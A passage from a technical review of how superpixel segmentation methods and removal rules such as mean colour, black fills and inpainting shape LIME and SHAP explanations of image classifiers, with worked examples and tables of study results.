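$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour and $d_s$ is the distance in pixels. Dividing by $S$ keeps the balance between the two similar whether the superpixels are large or small.

Suppose a user asks for 100 superpixels in a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, so $S=20$. Centre P lies in the sky, and centre Q lies 20 pixels to its right, on a bird. A pixel at the tip of the bird's wing is 6 pixels from P and 14 from Q. Its colour differs from P's by 10 units and from Q's by 4. With a compactness of 10, its distance is $\sqrt{10^2+10^2\times 0.3^2}=\sqrt{109}$, or about 10.4, to P and $\sqrt{4^2+10^2\times 0.7^2}=\sqrt{65}$, or about 8.1, to Q.

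| Compactness $m$ | Distance to P (sky) | Distance to Q (bird) | The pixel joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 8.1 | Q |
| 20 | 11.7 | 14.6 | P |

The two distances are equal at $m=\sqrt{210}$, or about 14.5. Below that value the wing tip is grouped with the bird, and above it with a patch of sky. At very high compactness, colour hardly matters and every pixel joins the nearest centre, which gives nearly square regions. *Exploring and Exploiting Diversity for Image Segmentation* (2017) describes the same trade-off, with regions following the grid more and the contours less as $m$ rises.

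### Felzenszwalb's graph method

Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher's algorithm, from 2004, starts with every pixel as its own region and merges regions step by step. It first blurs the image slightly, by an amount called sigma. It then lists all pairs of neighbouring pixels in order of their colour difference, smallest first. When the two pixels of a pair belong to different regions, the algorithm merges these regions if the difference is no greater than the tolerance of either one. The tolerance of a region $C$ is

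$$\mathrm{Int}(C)+\frac{s}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is its number of pixels and $s$ is a setting called the scale. $\mathrm{Int}(C)$ is the largest difference that the algorithm has bridged so far in building the region.

With a scale of 100, a single pixel has a tolerance of 100, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. A region of 50 pixels with bridged differences of up to 3 has a tolerance of 5, and a similar region of 1,000 pixels has a tolerance of 3.1. Small regions therefore merge more easily than large ones, which merge only across faint borders. A higher scale gives fewer and larger regions. More blur removes fine detail. A third setting, the minimum size, makes the algorithm merge any region still too small at the end into a neighbour.

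This method gives no direct control over the number or size of regions, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes that their size and shape are usually very irregular. A smooth sky can stay one region even if it shades from pale to deep blue, because the algorithm compares only neighbouring pixels. The method can suit a picture with small details in front of a large, unimportant background. VisuaLIME calls it the easiest of the four to tune, but warns that a badly chosen scale can produce "an unintelligible maze".

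Regions of very unequal size also cause a problem for LIME's sample weights, which depend only on how many units are off. A sample that lacks the whole sky gets the same weight as one that lacks a shirt button. For this method, VisuaLIME recommends measuring the distance between the images themselves.

### Compact watershed

The watershed method treats an image as a landscape. Each pixel's height is the local gradient, meaning how sharply the colour changes there, so edges become ridges and uniform areas become valleys. The algorithm places markers on a regular grid and floods the landscape from all of them at once. At each step it adds the lowest pixel bordering the flooded area to the basin that reached it. Two basins usually meet along a ridge, which becomes the border between two superpixels.

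The compact version adds a penalty to each pixel's height, equal to the compactness times the pixel's distance from the basin's marker. Suppose a weak edge has a height of 0.05. At a compactness of 0.001, a distance of 20 pixels adds 0.02, which is less than the edge. At 0.01, the same distance adds 0.2, which outweighs the edge. The border then moves towards the midpoint between the markers, whether or not the colour changes there. As with SLIC, the user chooses the number of regions, and a high compactness produces regions of similar size in a grid-like layout.

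| Algorithm | Setting | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | Kernel size | Fewer, larger regions |
| Quickshift | Maximum distance | Fewer, larger regions, up to a limit set by the window |
| Quickshift | Ratio | Colour matters more and position less |
| SLIC | Number of segments | More, smaller regions |
| SLIC | Compactness | More regular shapes that follow contours less closely |
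| Felzenszwalb | Scale | Fewer, larger regions |
| Felzenszwalb | Sigma | Less fine detail |
| Felzenszwalb | Minimum size | No regions below this size |
| Compact watershed | Number of markers | More, smaller regions |
| Compact watershed | Compactness | More regular shapes that follow contours less closely |

### Regular grids

The simplest method is to divide the image into equal squares, regardless of its content. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 units. A grid needs no seed and no settings apart from the square size, so anyone can reproduce it exactly. Unlike superpixels, the units are the same for every image of the same size, so an explainer can average scores across images by position. This is useful if the images are aligned, as with chest X-rays taken from the same angle, but not for holiday photographs.

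A grid's granularity is also easy to change, because cutting each square into four leaves all the old borders in place. But the borders don't follow the image's contents, so they cut through objects, and many squares mix an object with its background.

### Accuracy against regularity

Researchers in image processing usually judge superpixels by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines. The largest comparison so far, *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026), tests 31 methods on seven image collections. Of the four algorithms above, it includes only SLIC, but it also tests a plain grid.

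They sort the existing measures into five families:

- *Accuracy* measures agreement with the hand-drawn objects. The main score gives each superpixel to the object it overlaps most and reports the share of pixels that end up in the right object.
- *Contour* measures compare borders. Recall is the share of hand-drawn border pixels that lie close to a superpixel border, and precision is the share of superpixel border pixels that lie close to a hand-drawn one.
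- *Colour* measures how uniform each region is.
- *Regularity* measures how compact, smooth and similar the shapes are.
- *Topology* covers whether regions are connected, whether their number matches the request and whether fine regions fit inside coarser ones.

On a standard set of 200 outdoor photographs, SLIC had an accuracy of 0.956, a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.10. Low precision is normal because superpixel algorithms are designed to cut objects into pieces, so most of the borders they produce don't match any that a person would draw.

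Following contours conflicts with keeping shapes regular, because real objects have thin and jagged parts. The grid ranked first for regularity on all seven collections and last or next to last for accuracy. Other methods show the same conflict on the outdoor photographs. TurboPixels, an older algorithm, scored 0.942 for accuracy and 0.59 for regularity, compared with 0.956 and 0.39 for SLIC. SSN, which uses a neural network, scored 0.966 and 0.25. Walther and colleagues conclude that "no decomposition is uniquely optimal" and that methods have to be compared on several criteria.

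Accuracy and regularity do not always conflict. Some methods do badly on both, and the same team's method, which starts from outlines of whole objects, ranked first for accuracy and third for regularity on the outdoor photographs. However, it ranked 28th for accuracy on images of the retina, where the objects are thin blood vessels, so a method that works well on photographs may be a poor choice for medical images.

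Comparisons between methods also need to account for the actual number of regions, which often differs from the number requested. In one example, with 350 superpixels requested, one method produced 356 and another produced 427. The finer cut has an advantage because smaller regions are less likely to straddle an outline.

The topology scores matter when comparing explanations at different granularities. They measure how well fine regions fit inside coarser ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and SLIC scored 0.03. Going from 100 to 200 SLIC superpixels therefore draws largely new borders instead of just splitting the existing units. If an object's score in the explanation changes, the cause could be the finer cut or the moved borders. Methods that build a hierarchy by merging regions can score 1, which means their coarse units are exact unions of their fine ones.

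### Cutting without the model

Quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed all work from the image alone. LIME's code segments the image before it first calls the model. With the same settings and seed, two classifiers that disagree about a photograph get identical units, which makes their explanations easy to compare.

Superpixel borders follow colour, but the model may respond to something else. *Superpixel Anything* points out that colour does not always reveal even the outlines of objects. A model that recognises a zebra by its stripes needs black and white together, but an algorithm that groups similar colours tends to put them in separate superpixels. Comparing superpixels with hand-drawn outlines cannot expose this mismatch, because the outlines come from people, not from the model. Walther and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet systematically established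 how their measures relate to performance in later tasks.

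## What it means to switch a unit off

The score of a superpixel or a word compares its presence with its absence, so it depends on what the explainer counts as absence.

An image classifier needs a colour value at every pixel, and no value means "nothing here". Even zero is a colour. It is black in raw pixel values, and mid-grey in the many networks that first subtract the average colour of their training photographs. Sokol and Flach therefore call the removal of a superpixel "ill-defined". A vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of square patches, is an exception because it can skip patches. But skipping them requires access to the model's internals, and a superpixel with a curved border covers some patches only in part.

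Most explainers therefore put something else in the region.

| Removal rule | What fills the region | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | The average of the region's own pixels | Uniform regions barely change |
| Fixed colour | Black, grey or another single colour | The model may associate the colour with a class |
| Random colour | A new colour for each region | Some colours may favour a class, and results vary between runs |
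| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Shapes and colours often remain recognisable |
| Noise | Random pixel values | The pattern is unlike anything in ordinary photographs |
| Shuffling | The region's own pixels in random order | The colours remain |
| Foreign patch | Part of another photograph | The patch may contain evidence for another class |
| Inpainting | New content based on the surroundings | The new content may restore what it should hide |

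The choice of how to switch a unit off can reverse the ranking of units, even in a linear model. Suppose the output is $x_1+5x_2$, with $x_1=10$ and $x_2=1$. Setting each value to zero in turn lowers the output by 10 and by 5, so $x_1$ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead raises the output by 0.5 and by 2.5 on average, so $x_2$ matters more. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, zeroing ranks units by coefficient times value, while adding noise ranks them by coefficient alone.

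### Deleting a word or masking it

Text classifiers usually accept inputs of any length, so an explainer can delete a word. Deletion changes nothing else for a bag-of-words model, but if the model takes word order into account, it also moves every later word forward. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, note that a word's embedding often depends on its position, so deleting one word can alter how the model represents the others.

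Masking replaces the word with a placeholder. The other words keep their positions, but the placeholder may never have appeared in the model's training data.

Deleting a word and masking it can also measure different things. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not good but the acting is good" leaves a fluent sentence that praises the plot, so the score for "not" measures the difference in output between two opposite claims about the plot. Masking it gives "The plot is ___ good", where the gap could also have held "very". The score then measures how the output changes when the model has the actual word rather than a gap. Deleting "plot" leaves "The is not good", which is ungrammatical, so part of any change in output could be a reaction to the broken grammar.

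Sridhar and colleagues tested three ways to switch off words in medical exam questions given to the language model Llama 3.1. They replaced the words with a placeholder, deleted them, or used a setting that hides them from the model's internal processing. They ran similar comparisons on images and tables, and found that the effect of changing the replacement was inconsistent across their data.

### What the mean colour leaves visible

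Sokol and Flach show that LIME's default rule for images, which fills a switched-off superpixel with its mean colour, can leave a prediction almost unchanged. In their example, a network labels a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability fell to 9% when they blacked out every superpixel except one, but only to 77% when they filled the same superpixels with their mean colours. If the remaining superpixel always stays visible, the Shapley values of the others must add up to 74 percentage points with black but only 6 with the mean colour.

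To find out whether this was typical, they drew 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and resized them to 256 by 256 pixels. They used SLIC to cut each one into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 regions. The model was Inception v3. They compared eight rules for colouring the covered regions: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, and each region's mean colour. For every photograph, cut and rule, they covered every number of regions from none to all, with 20 random patterns for each number. They then squared the change in the probability of the original top class. By this measure, the husky's fall to 77% counts as 0.004 and its fall to 9% as 0.55.

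The mean colour changed the output less than any other rule, and the gap widened as the number of regions rose from 5 to 40. The other seven rules gave similar results to one another at every granularity. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid the mean colour.

The reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. A small region is therefore nearly uniform, and its mean looks much like the original. For one colour channel, let $x_u$ be the value of pixel $u$, $\bar x_J$ the mean of region $J$, $|J|$ its number of pixels and $r$ a fixed colour. Then

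$$\sum_{u\in J}(x_u-r)^2=\sum_{u\in J}(x_u-\bar x_J)^2+|J|\,(\bar x_J-r)^2$$

The left side is the total squared change when the fixed colour covers the region. The first term on the right is the total squared change when the region's mean colour covers it. The mean colour therefore preserves the region's overall colour, which is exactly what the last term describes.

Take a strip of four pixels with the values 10, 20, 80 and 90, and cover all of it:

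| Cut | Change with mean colour | Change with black |
|---|---|---|
| One region of four pixels | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Two regions of two pixels | 100 | 15,000 |
| Four regions of one pixel | 0 | 15,000 |

If each region is filled with its own mean colour, splitting a region never increases the total squared change in pixel values, while filling with black gives the same total however the image is divided. Squared pixel differences are only a rough guide to what a network responds to, but the trend matches the experiment.

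Good superpixels make the problem worse because their borders follow the outlines of objects. Covering neighbouring regions with their slightly different mean colours therefore leaves a mosaic in which the object is still recognisable. Using a single fixed colour removes the borders between covered neighbours, but not the border between a covered region and a visible one. Out-of-focus backgrounds, as in portraits, can be so uniform that the mean colour fails to hide even large regions.

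Using more superpixels to see finer detail therefore also weakens LIME's removal rule. This alone can shrink the scores, which also shrink when a border splits an object the model needs whole.

### How region size affects other removal rules

Other rules also depend on region size, though not always in the same direction. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared five fills: the dataset's average colour, patches from random training images, a colour drawn from the photograph, a classical inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model, which generates realistic images. They covered random superpixels with each fill and recorded the probability of the original class.

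Smaller regions led to lower probabilities with the first three fills but higher ones with the two inpainting methods, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly from its surroundings. The average colour of a dataset is a single fixed grey, so the result for that fill doesn't contradict what Sokol and Flach found when filling each region with its own mean. Smaller regions make a photograph with grey patches harder for the model to recognise, but they make inpainting and the region's own mean hide less. The number of regions and the removal rule therefore have to be chosen together.

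In the comparison by Blücher and colleagues, the fill had the largest effect on the probability, followed by the number of superpixels and the model, and the shape of the regions had the smallest. Papillon and colleagues ranked the partition first. But Blücher and colleagues measured how well the prediction was preserved, so their ranking may not hold for the scores in an explanation.

Sokol and Flach take the husky's 77% probability to show that the mean colour failed to hide the dog, whereas Blücher and colleagues treat a high remaining probability as a sign that the model can still handle the altered picture reliably. Which reading is right depends on what was covered. The probability should stay high when only irrelevant background is covered and fall when the whole dog is. Both experiments covered regions at random, so neither separates the two cases.

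### The trouble with black

Filling a superpixel with black may hide more than filling it with the mean colour, but black can also add evidence for a class. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that a fixed colour fairly represents absence only if the model associates that colour with no class. Their fixed colours gave similar results, but these were averaged over 100 photographs, which could conceal a strong bias towards a few classes.

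Radar images of floods show this bias clearly because water appears dark in them. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained a network to map water and then replaced parts of the images in five ways. They scored each region by how much replacing it lowered the predicted probability of water, averaged over the rest of the mapped water. When they filled regions with the darkest value in the image, the model tended to classify the patch as water. Almost every region got a positive score, and dry land scored higher than water. These scores were a poor guide to which regions the model relied on. When Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions starting with the highest-scoring, the water map in most groups of scenes stayed fairly accurate until 60% to 95% of the regions were gone.

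Other fills gave contradictory maps for the same predictions. Filling regions with the average colour of dry land made water regions support the prediction in some scenes and count against it in others. Shuffling the pixels produced maps that highlighted shorelines. Noise was no more neutral than black, because the model labelled noisy regions as water whatever they had shown before.

Sridhar and colleagues found a similar bias in a classifier of brain scans. Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained fully visible. The problem also occurs with ordinary photographs. Picard and colleagues gave a standard network images that contained only a fill, and it predicted a class with high confidence for several fills.

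The effect of a fill also depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. The standard version lost confidence quickly when plain colours covered random regions. The other, whose training included many artificially altered pictures, still recognised heavily covered photographs. So a person cannot tell by looking at a grey patch whether it will affect a particular model's output.

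The husky's fall from 83% to 9% could therefore be due to the loss of the dog or the effect of so much black. The experiment supports the claim that the mean colour hides too little, but it doesn't show that filling a region with black correctly measures the effect of its absence.

Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's output instead of the fill. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It fits these numbers so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the complete inputs as closely as possible. This reduced the bias in images, text and tables, and often worked better than retraining the whole model. With MCal, the brain-scan regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the original prediction better when shown alone. However, that test favours MCal, because the method is trained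 to keep the original prediction when parts are missing, even when the missing part is the tumour.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

Another response is to make the altered picture look like a real one. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ask how the classifier's decision would change if it had not received a certain region. They use a generative model to fill the region with content that is plausible given the rest of the picture. They argue that blur and noise produce images far from any the classifier was built for.

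Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built an inpainting network into LIME and two other methods. In one of their photographs, covering part of a freight car with a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there.

They also tested how well each fill removes an object by replacing only the bird in 1,000 bird photographs and checking how often a classifier still named the right species.

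| Fill | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur, grey and noise all leave the bird's silhouette visible, whereas inpainting removes it. Some of the remaining 8.9% could come from the habitat, which is legitimate background evidence. Noise gave the lowest figure, but it isn't necessarily the best rule, because it may confuse the classifier as well as hide the bird. Blur was weak even when applied to the whole picture, leaving an average probability of 0.32 for the original class across 2,000 photographs.

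Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, nevertheless see a use for mild distortions. Instead of filling a switched-off superpixel with its mean colour, as LIME does by default, they blurred it, added noise or changed its contrast. They then compared the explanation of a clean photograph with that of a degraded copy. When the distortion in the superpixels matched that in the copy, the two explanations were at least as close as with the mean colour, at least with LIME's usual distance between samples. This is only weak evidence that the explanations are better, because closeness was measured by the absolute differences between scores. A distortion that barely affects the output can therefore do well by making all the scores small.

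Inpainting has its own drawbacks. Agarwal and Nguyen's network took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so LIME's 1,000 samples would take more than three minutes. When the network had to fill in the background around a bird, it also put feathers and beaks into the scenery. This matters for LIME because its random samples often hide much of a picture.

Of the five fills that Blücher and colleagues compared, diffusion models best preserved the original class. Their results also closely resembled those of a vision transformer that skipped the hidden patches. Skipping patches adds no artificial pixels that could bias the model, so this resemblance is the best evidence for realistic infilling.

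Picard and colleagues object that inpainting can put back the evidence it should remove. They return to the classifier that recognises huskies or wolves by the snow. If the explainer hides some snow, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow and the output hardly changes. If the explainer hides the animal, the inpainter may again add snow, which strengthens the evidence the model uses. The explanation would then fail to show the model's mistaken reliance on snow, which black patches could reveal.

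This objection is decisive if the score should show which pixels the model uses. It has less force if the score should show what a region adds to the information in the rest of the picture, which is closer to the question Chang and colleagues ask. A patch of snow surrounded by snow adds little, so a score near zero is correct. For someone checking a model for faults, it usually matters more which pixels the model uses. The size of the regions also affects the score, since an inpainter can easily restore one small patch of snow but has less to infer it from if a single unit contains all the snow.

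No standard fill solves both problems. Picard and colleagues tested 11 of them for how much information they remove and how far they take the picture from the training data. The fills that removed more information also took the picture further from the training data. Picard and colleagues instead compute a neutral image for each model by adjusting a picture until the signals entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. This image looks very different from one network to the next. It offered a better compromise than the standard fills, but computing it requires access to the network's internal signals, which users of a black box don't have.

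## Experiments on how segmentation changes image explanations

To measure how segmentation affects an explanation, researchers vary the segmentation and keep the model, the image and the removal rule fixed. They agree that the explanation changes but disagree on which segmentation is best, largely because they measure different things.

### Overlap with human markings

An early experiment, from 2019, compared LIME's explanations with what a person considers relevant. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Ludwig Schallner and three colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell malaria-infected blood cells from healthy ones, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They chose 100 pictures of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and kept the 85 that the network classified correctly. They marked the sign in each picture by hand and ran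 LIME with four superpixel methods. They then compared LIME's highest-scoring superpixel with the marked area using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Superpixel method | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
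| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that other segmentation methods suit LIME better than quickshift does. But they tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this same overlap, and tuned quickshift did slightly better than Felzenszwalb's method. Much of the gap between default quickshift and the other methods could therefore come from its settings.

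The top scores are also surprisingly high. A superpixel rarely matches a hand-drawn outline to within 2%, let alone on nearly every picture. The calculation may have also counted the background outside both regions as agreement, which would explain the high scores. Two regions that each fill 2% of a picture could then score 0.96 without overlapping.

Even an accurate overlap score would be weak evidence about the model, because the model may rely on something that a person would not mark. A correct explanation of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow, so it would have almost no overlap with a person's marking of the animal. Schallner and colleagues also trained a network to recognise stress in tobacco plants, but dropped the case because it reached only 50% accuracy on two classes. If an explanation of that network had matched an expert's markings,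 it would have been misleading, since the network had not learned to recognise stress.

The overlap also depends on the shape of the superpixel. If LIME picks the right place but the superpixel is twice as large as the parasite, the score cannot exceed 0.5. The experiment therefore partly measures how well each segmentation algorithm outlines parasites.

In *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024) ran a larger comparison of this kind. They explained a network's diagnoses for 2,000 X-rays and compared LIME's top one, two or four superpixels with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with nothing in common. For the network's top prediction, tuned SLIC averaged 0.558 and tuned Felzenszwalb 0.559.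 Quickshift came last again, with 0.607 after tuning and 0.619 before.

The range is only 0.06 wide, and no segmentation came close to the radiologists' boxes. In one of the paper's examples, a divergence of 0.56 corresponds to a Jaccard coefficient of 0.10. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar prefer the divergence partly because the Jaccard coefficient is zero whenever two regions don't overlap, whether they are close together or far apart. But the divergence also compares maps pixel by pixel, so in its exact form it equals 1 for any two regions that don't overlap, regardless of distance.

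Quickshift does not always come last. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification* prefers it to SLIC because the Quickshift explanation covered more of the target object, but this judgement comes from a brief visual comparison.

The comparison in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also used 500 samples per explanation, half of LIME's default.

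### Scanned pages and text boxes

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, judged segmentations by the model's behaviour instead of human markings. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 16 types of document. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and were often confused by the network. In every run, LIME kept each unit with probability one half and covered the others with black.

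Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tested a plain grid of 4 by 4 rectangles. They also tested text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, both alone and combined with a grid that divides the rest of the page into 1, 16, 100, 200 or 300 cells.

They used four measures:

- *Rank consistency* is the average correlation between the rankings of units when LIME explains the same page several times with new random samples. Identical rankings score 1.
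- *R squared* measures local fidelity, as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.
- *Insertion* starts with all units covered and uncovers them from most to least important. The score is the model's average confidence along the way, so higher is better.
- *Deletion* starts with the full page and covers the units in the same order, so lower is better.

| Units | Rank consistency | R squared | Insertion | Deletion |
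|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 background | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |

Text boxes beat both superpixel methods on all four measures. Quickshift did especially badly, although its deletion score is the second best of all nine segmentations. That score is misleading because the model's confidence collapsed quickly whichever pieces were blacked out first. If an explainer ranked the units at random, its insertion and deletion scores would be the same on average, because both would show the model random selections of units. Quickshift's two scores differ by only 0.007, compared with 0.733 for text boxes, so Quickshift's rankings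 were hardly better than random.

### How text boxes exposed a shortcut

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that differ by document type, so a model can learn to recognise the code instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier findings that models rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions and that standard LIME explanations do not reveal this reliance.

In a manual check of 60 pages, the code had the highest score on 15 when the segments were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone who looked only at the top few superpixels would have missed it.

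Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the size of the superpixels. A code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding background, which they argue dilutes its score. But merging the code with background that has no effect on the output would not lower the score, because covering the merged patch would lower the output just as much as covering the code alone. The score may be low because the patch contains other marks that count against the predicted type and cancel part of the code's effect. A superpixel border may also run through the code, so that its pieces share the score. SLIC did split the code in one of their examples, but the model relied on the code so heavily that the pieces still stood out.

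The count of 15 pages favours text boxes, because it leaves out any page where SLIC ranked the code high and text boxes did not. A more direct test would be to cover only the code on each page and check whether the predicted type changes. The example still shows the danger of judging explanations by human markings. A person asked to mark what makes a page an invoice would probably choose the table of prices, and the explanation that revealed the shortcut would score poorly.

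### Fewer units give steadier rankings

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the steadier rankings to units that match the structure of the page. Their plain grid contradicts this, because it ignores the page's content and still has the highest consistency. The number of units is a better explanation. In their combined segmentations, the text boxes stay the same and only the background grid becomes finer:

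| Background cells | Rank consistency | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.179 |
| 16 | 0.843 | 0.522 |
| 100 | 0.763 | 0.389 |
| 200 | 0.688 | 0.304 |
| 300 | 0.615 | 0.266 |

With 100 or more background cells, the rankings were less steady than SLIC's, even though the segmentation still included the text boxes. With many units, most scores are so small that sampling error easily changes their order. Steady rankings are therefore not enough to recommend a segmentation, since cutting every page in half would probably make them very steady but provide very little information.

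Consistency also depends on the removal rule. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten explanations for each of 100 images, keeping each image's superpixels fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, but 0.852 and 0.723 for two versions that fill in removed superpixels by inpainting.

### Units that leave part of the page out

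The low insertion score for text boxes with one background unit needs a different explanation. Text boxes alone do not partition the page. The rest of the page belongs to no unit, so it presumably stays visible in every sample and throughout the insertion and deletion tests. When Telnoff and colleagues made this background a unit, LIME could black it out too. Insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359, so the ranking did worse than a random one would. Yet this segmentation has the highest R squared of all nine, probably because blacking out the whole background changes the output so much that a surrogate can reproduce much of the variation with the background's coefficient alone.

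SLIC's superpixels cover the entire page, so text boxes with a 4 by 4 background, which also cover it, are a fairer comparison than text boxes alone. The text boxes with the background scored higher than SLIC on insertion (0.522 against 0.374), but SLIC had the better deletion score (0.089 against 0.133). The text boxes still lead if we subtract deletion from insertion (0.389 against 0.285), but by much less than in the headline figures.

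The best segmentation therefore depends on the measure. The plain grid gives the most stable rankings, text boxes with one background unit give the highest R squared, and text boxes alone give the best insertion and deletion scores.

### Segmentation compared with other ingredients

Explanation methods usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing LIME with SHAP may really mean comparing their default settings. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined parts of these methods into more than 300 versions. They tested the versions on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took almost a billion model runs.

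The experiments divided each image into either a 7 by 7 grid of squares or SLIC superpixels, with a target of 49. Because the numbers of units were similar, any difference between the two should come mainly from where the borders run. The experiments also varied the random samples, the formula that turns outputs into scores, and how pixels get their scores. Either the whole unit gets one score, or each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores of nearby units, which smooths the map.

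The formulas included LIME's regression, Kernel SHAP's weighted version of it, and two simpler ones that use averages. RISE scores a unit by the model's average output when the unit is visible. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) scores it by the original output minus the average output when the unit is hidden.

Pihlgren and Främling judged the maps by covering pixels from least to most influential, then from most to least, and recording the model's average confidence each time. The score is the first average minus the second, in percentage points, which is essentially insertion minus deletion. The table gives averages over all sampling methods, with the same kind of smoothed mask for both segmentations.

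| Segmentation | Scores given to | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whole units | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Pixels | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Whole units | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Pixels | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

With whole units, replacing the grid with SLIC raised the score by 2.2 to 2.9 points. Changing the formula changed the score by at most 1.2 points. Smoothing closed much of the gap between the grid and SLIC, so a smoothed grid scored close to unsmoothed SLIC.

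The sampling method had an even larger effect. With thousands of samples, LIME's formula scored 25.8 when a coin flip decided whether to hide each unit, but 18.2 when most samples had very few or very many units hidden. Kernel SHAP uses the second method by default, but its formula also did better with coin flips, scoring 24.0 compared with 18.8.

The formula mattered more when samples were scarce. With 50 random samples, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8, while PDA and RISE scored 16.0. A regression with 49 units has 50 numbers to estimate, including the constant, so 50 samples leave no extra samples to average out the noise. With 400 samples, LIME's score rose to 24.1. A fair test of a fine segmentation therefore needs enough samples.

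Pihlgren and Främling tested only two segmentations and one granularity, so they cannot tell whether SLIC would still do better with 20 or 200 units. They also doubt that scores of this kind can be used to compare different types of map, and note that no one knows how well the scores predict how useful an explanation is to people.

### Changing the size of the regions

Schlegel and Hänsch varied region size and shape together in their study of flood maps. On radar images of 512 by 512 pixels, they used squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and SLIC superpixels of matching size. They replaced one region at a time with the average value of dry land.

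Regions of similar size had leave-one-out scores in the same range whatever their shape, but smaller regions had lower scores. If the model needed the whole object, removing a small piece would change its output as much as removing a large one. The lower scores suggest that the evidence for water is spread across the scene, so losing one small piece matters little. A score of 0.1 for a small square also indicates more importance per pixel than the same score for a large one.

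A large square that contains a narrow river and the land on both sides gets a single score, and nobody can tell which part produced it. Superpixels that followed the river reduced this problem. Small squares did too, but they require many more model runs, because each square needs its own run and an image divided without overlap has 16 of the largest squares and 4,096 of the smallest. Schlegel and Hänsch compared sizes and shapes by eye and ran their deletion test only on squares 32 pixels wide. Their preference for small or well-aligned regions is therefore more about how readable the maps are than how faithful they are to the model.

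The right segment size also depends on the cue the model has learned. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that coarse grids favour diffuse cues, while fine grids may capture localised ones better but with more noise. The sepia tint of a photograph is a diffuse cue, and an identification code is a localised one. The paper recommends reporting results at several granularities, since a user looking for an unknown fault cannot know its size in advance.

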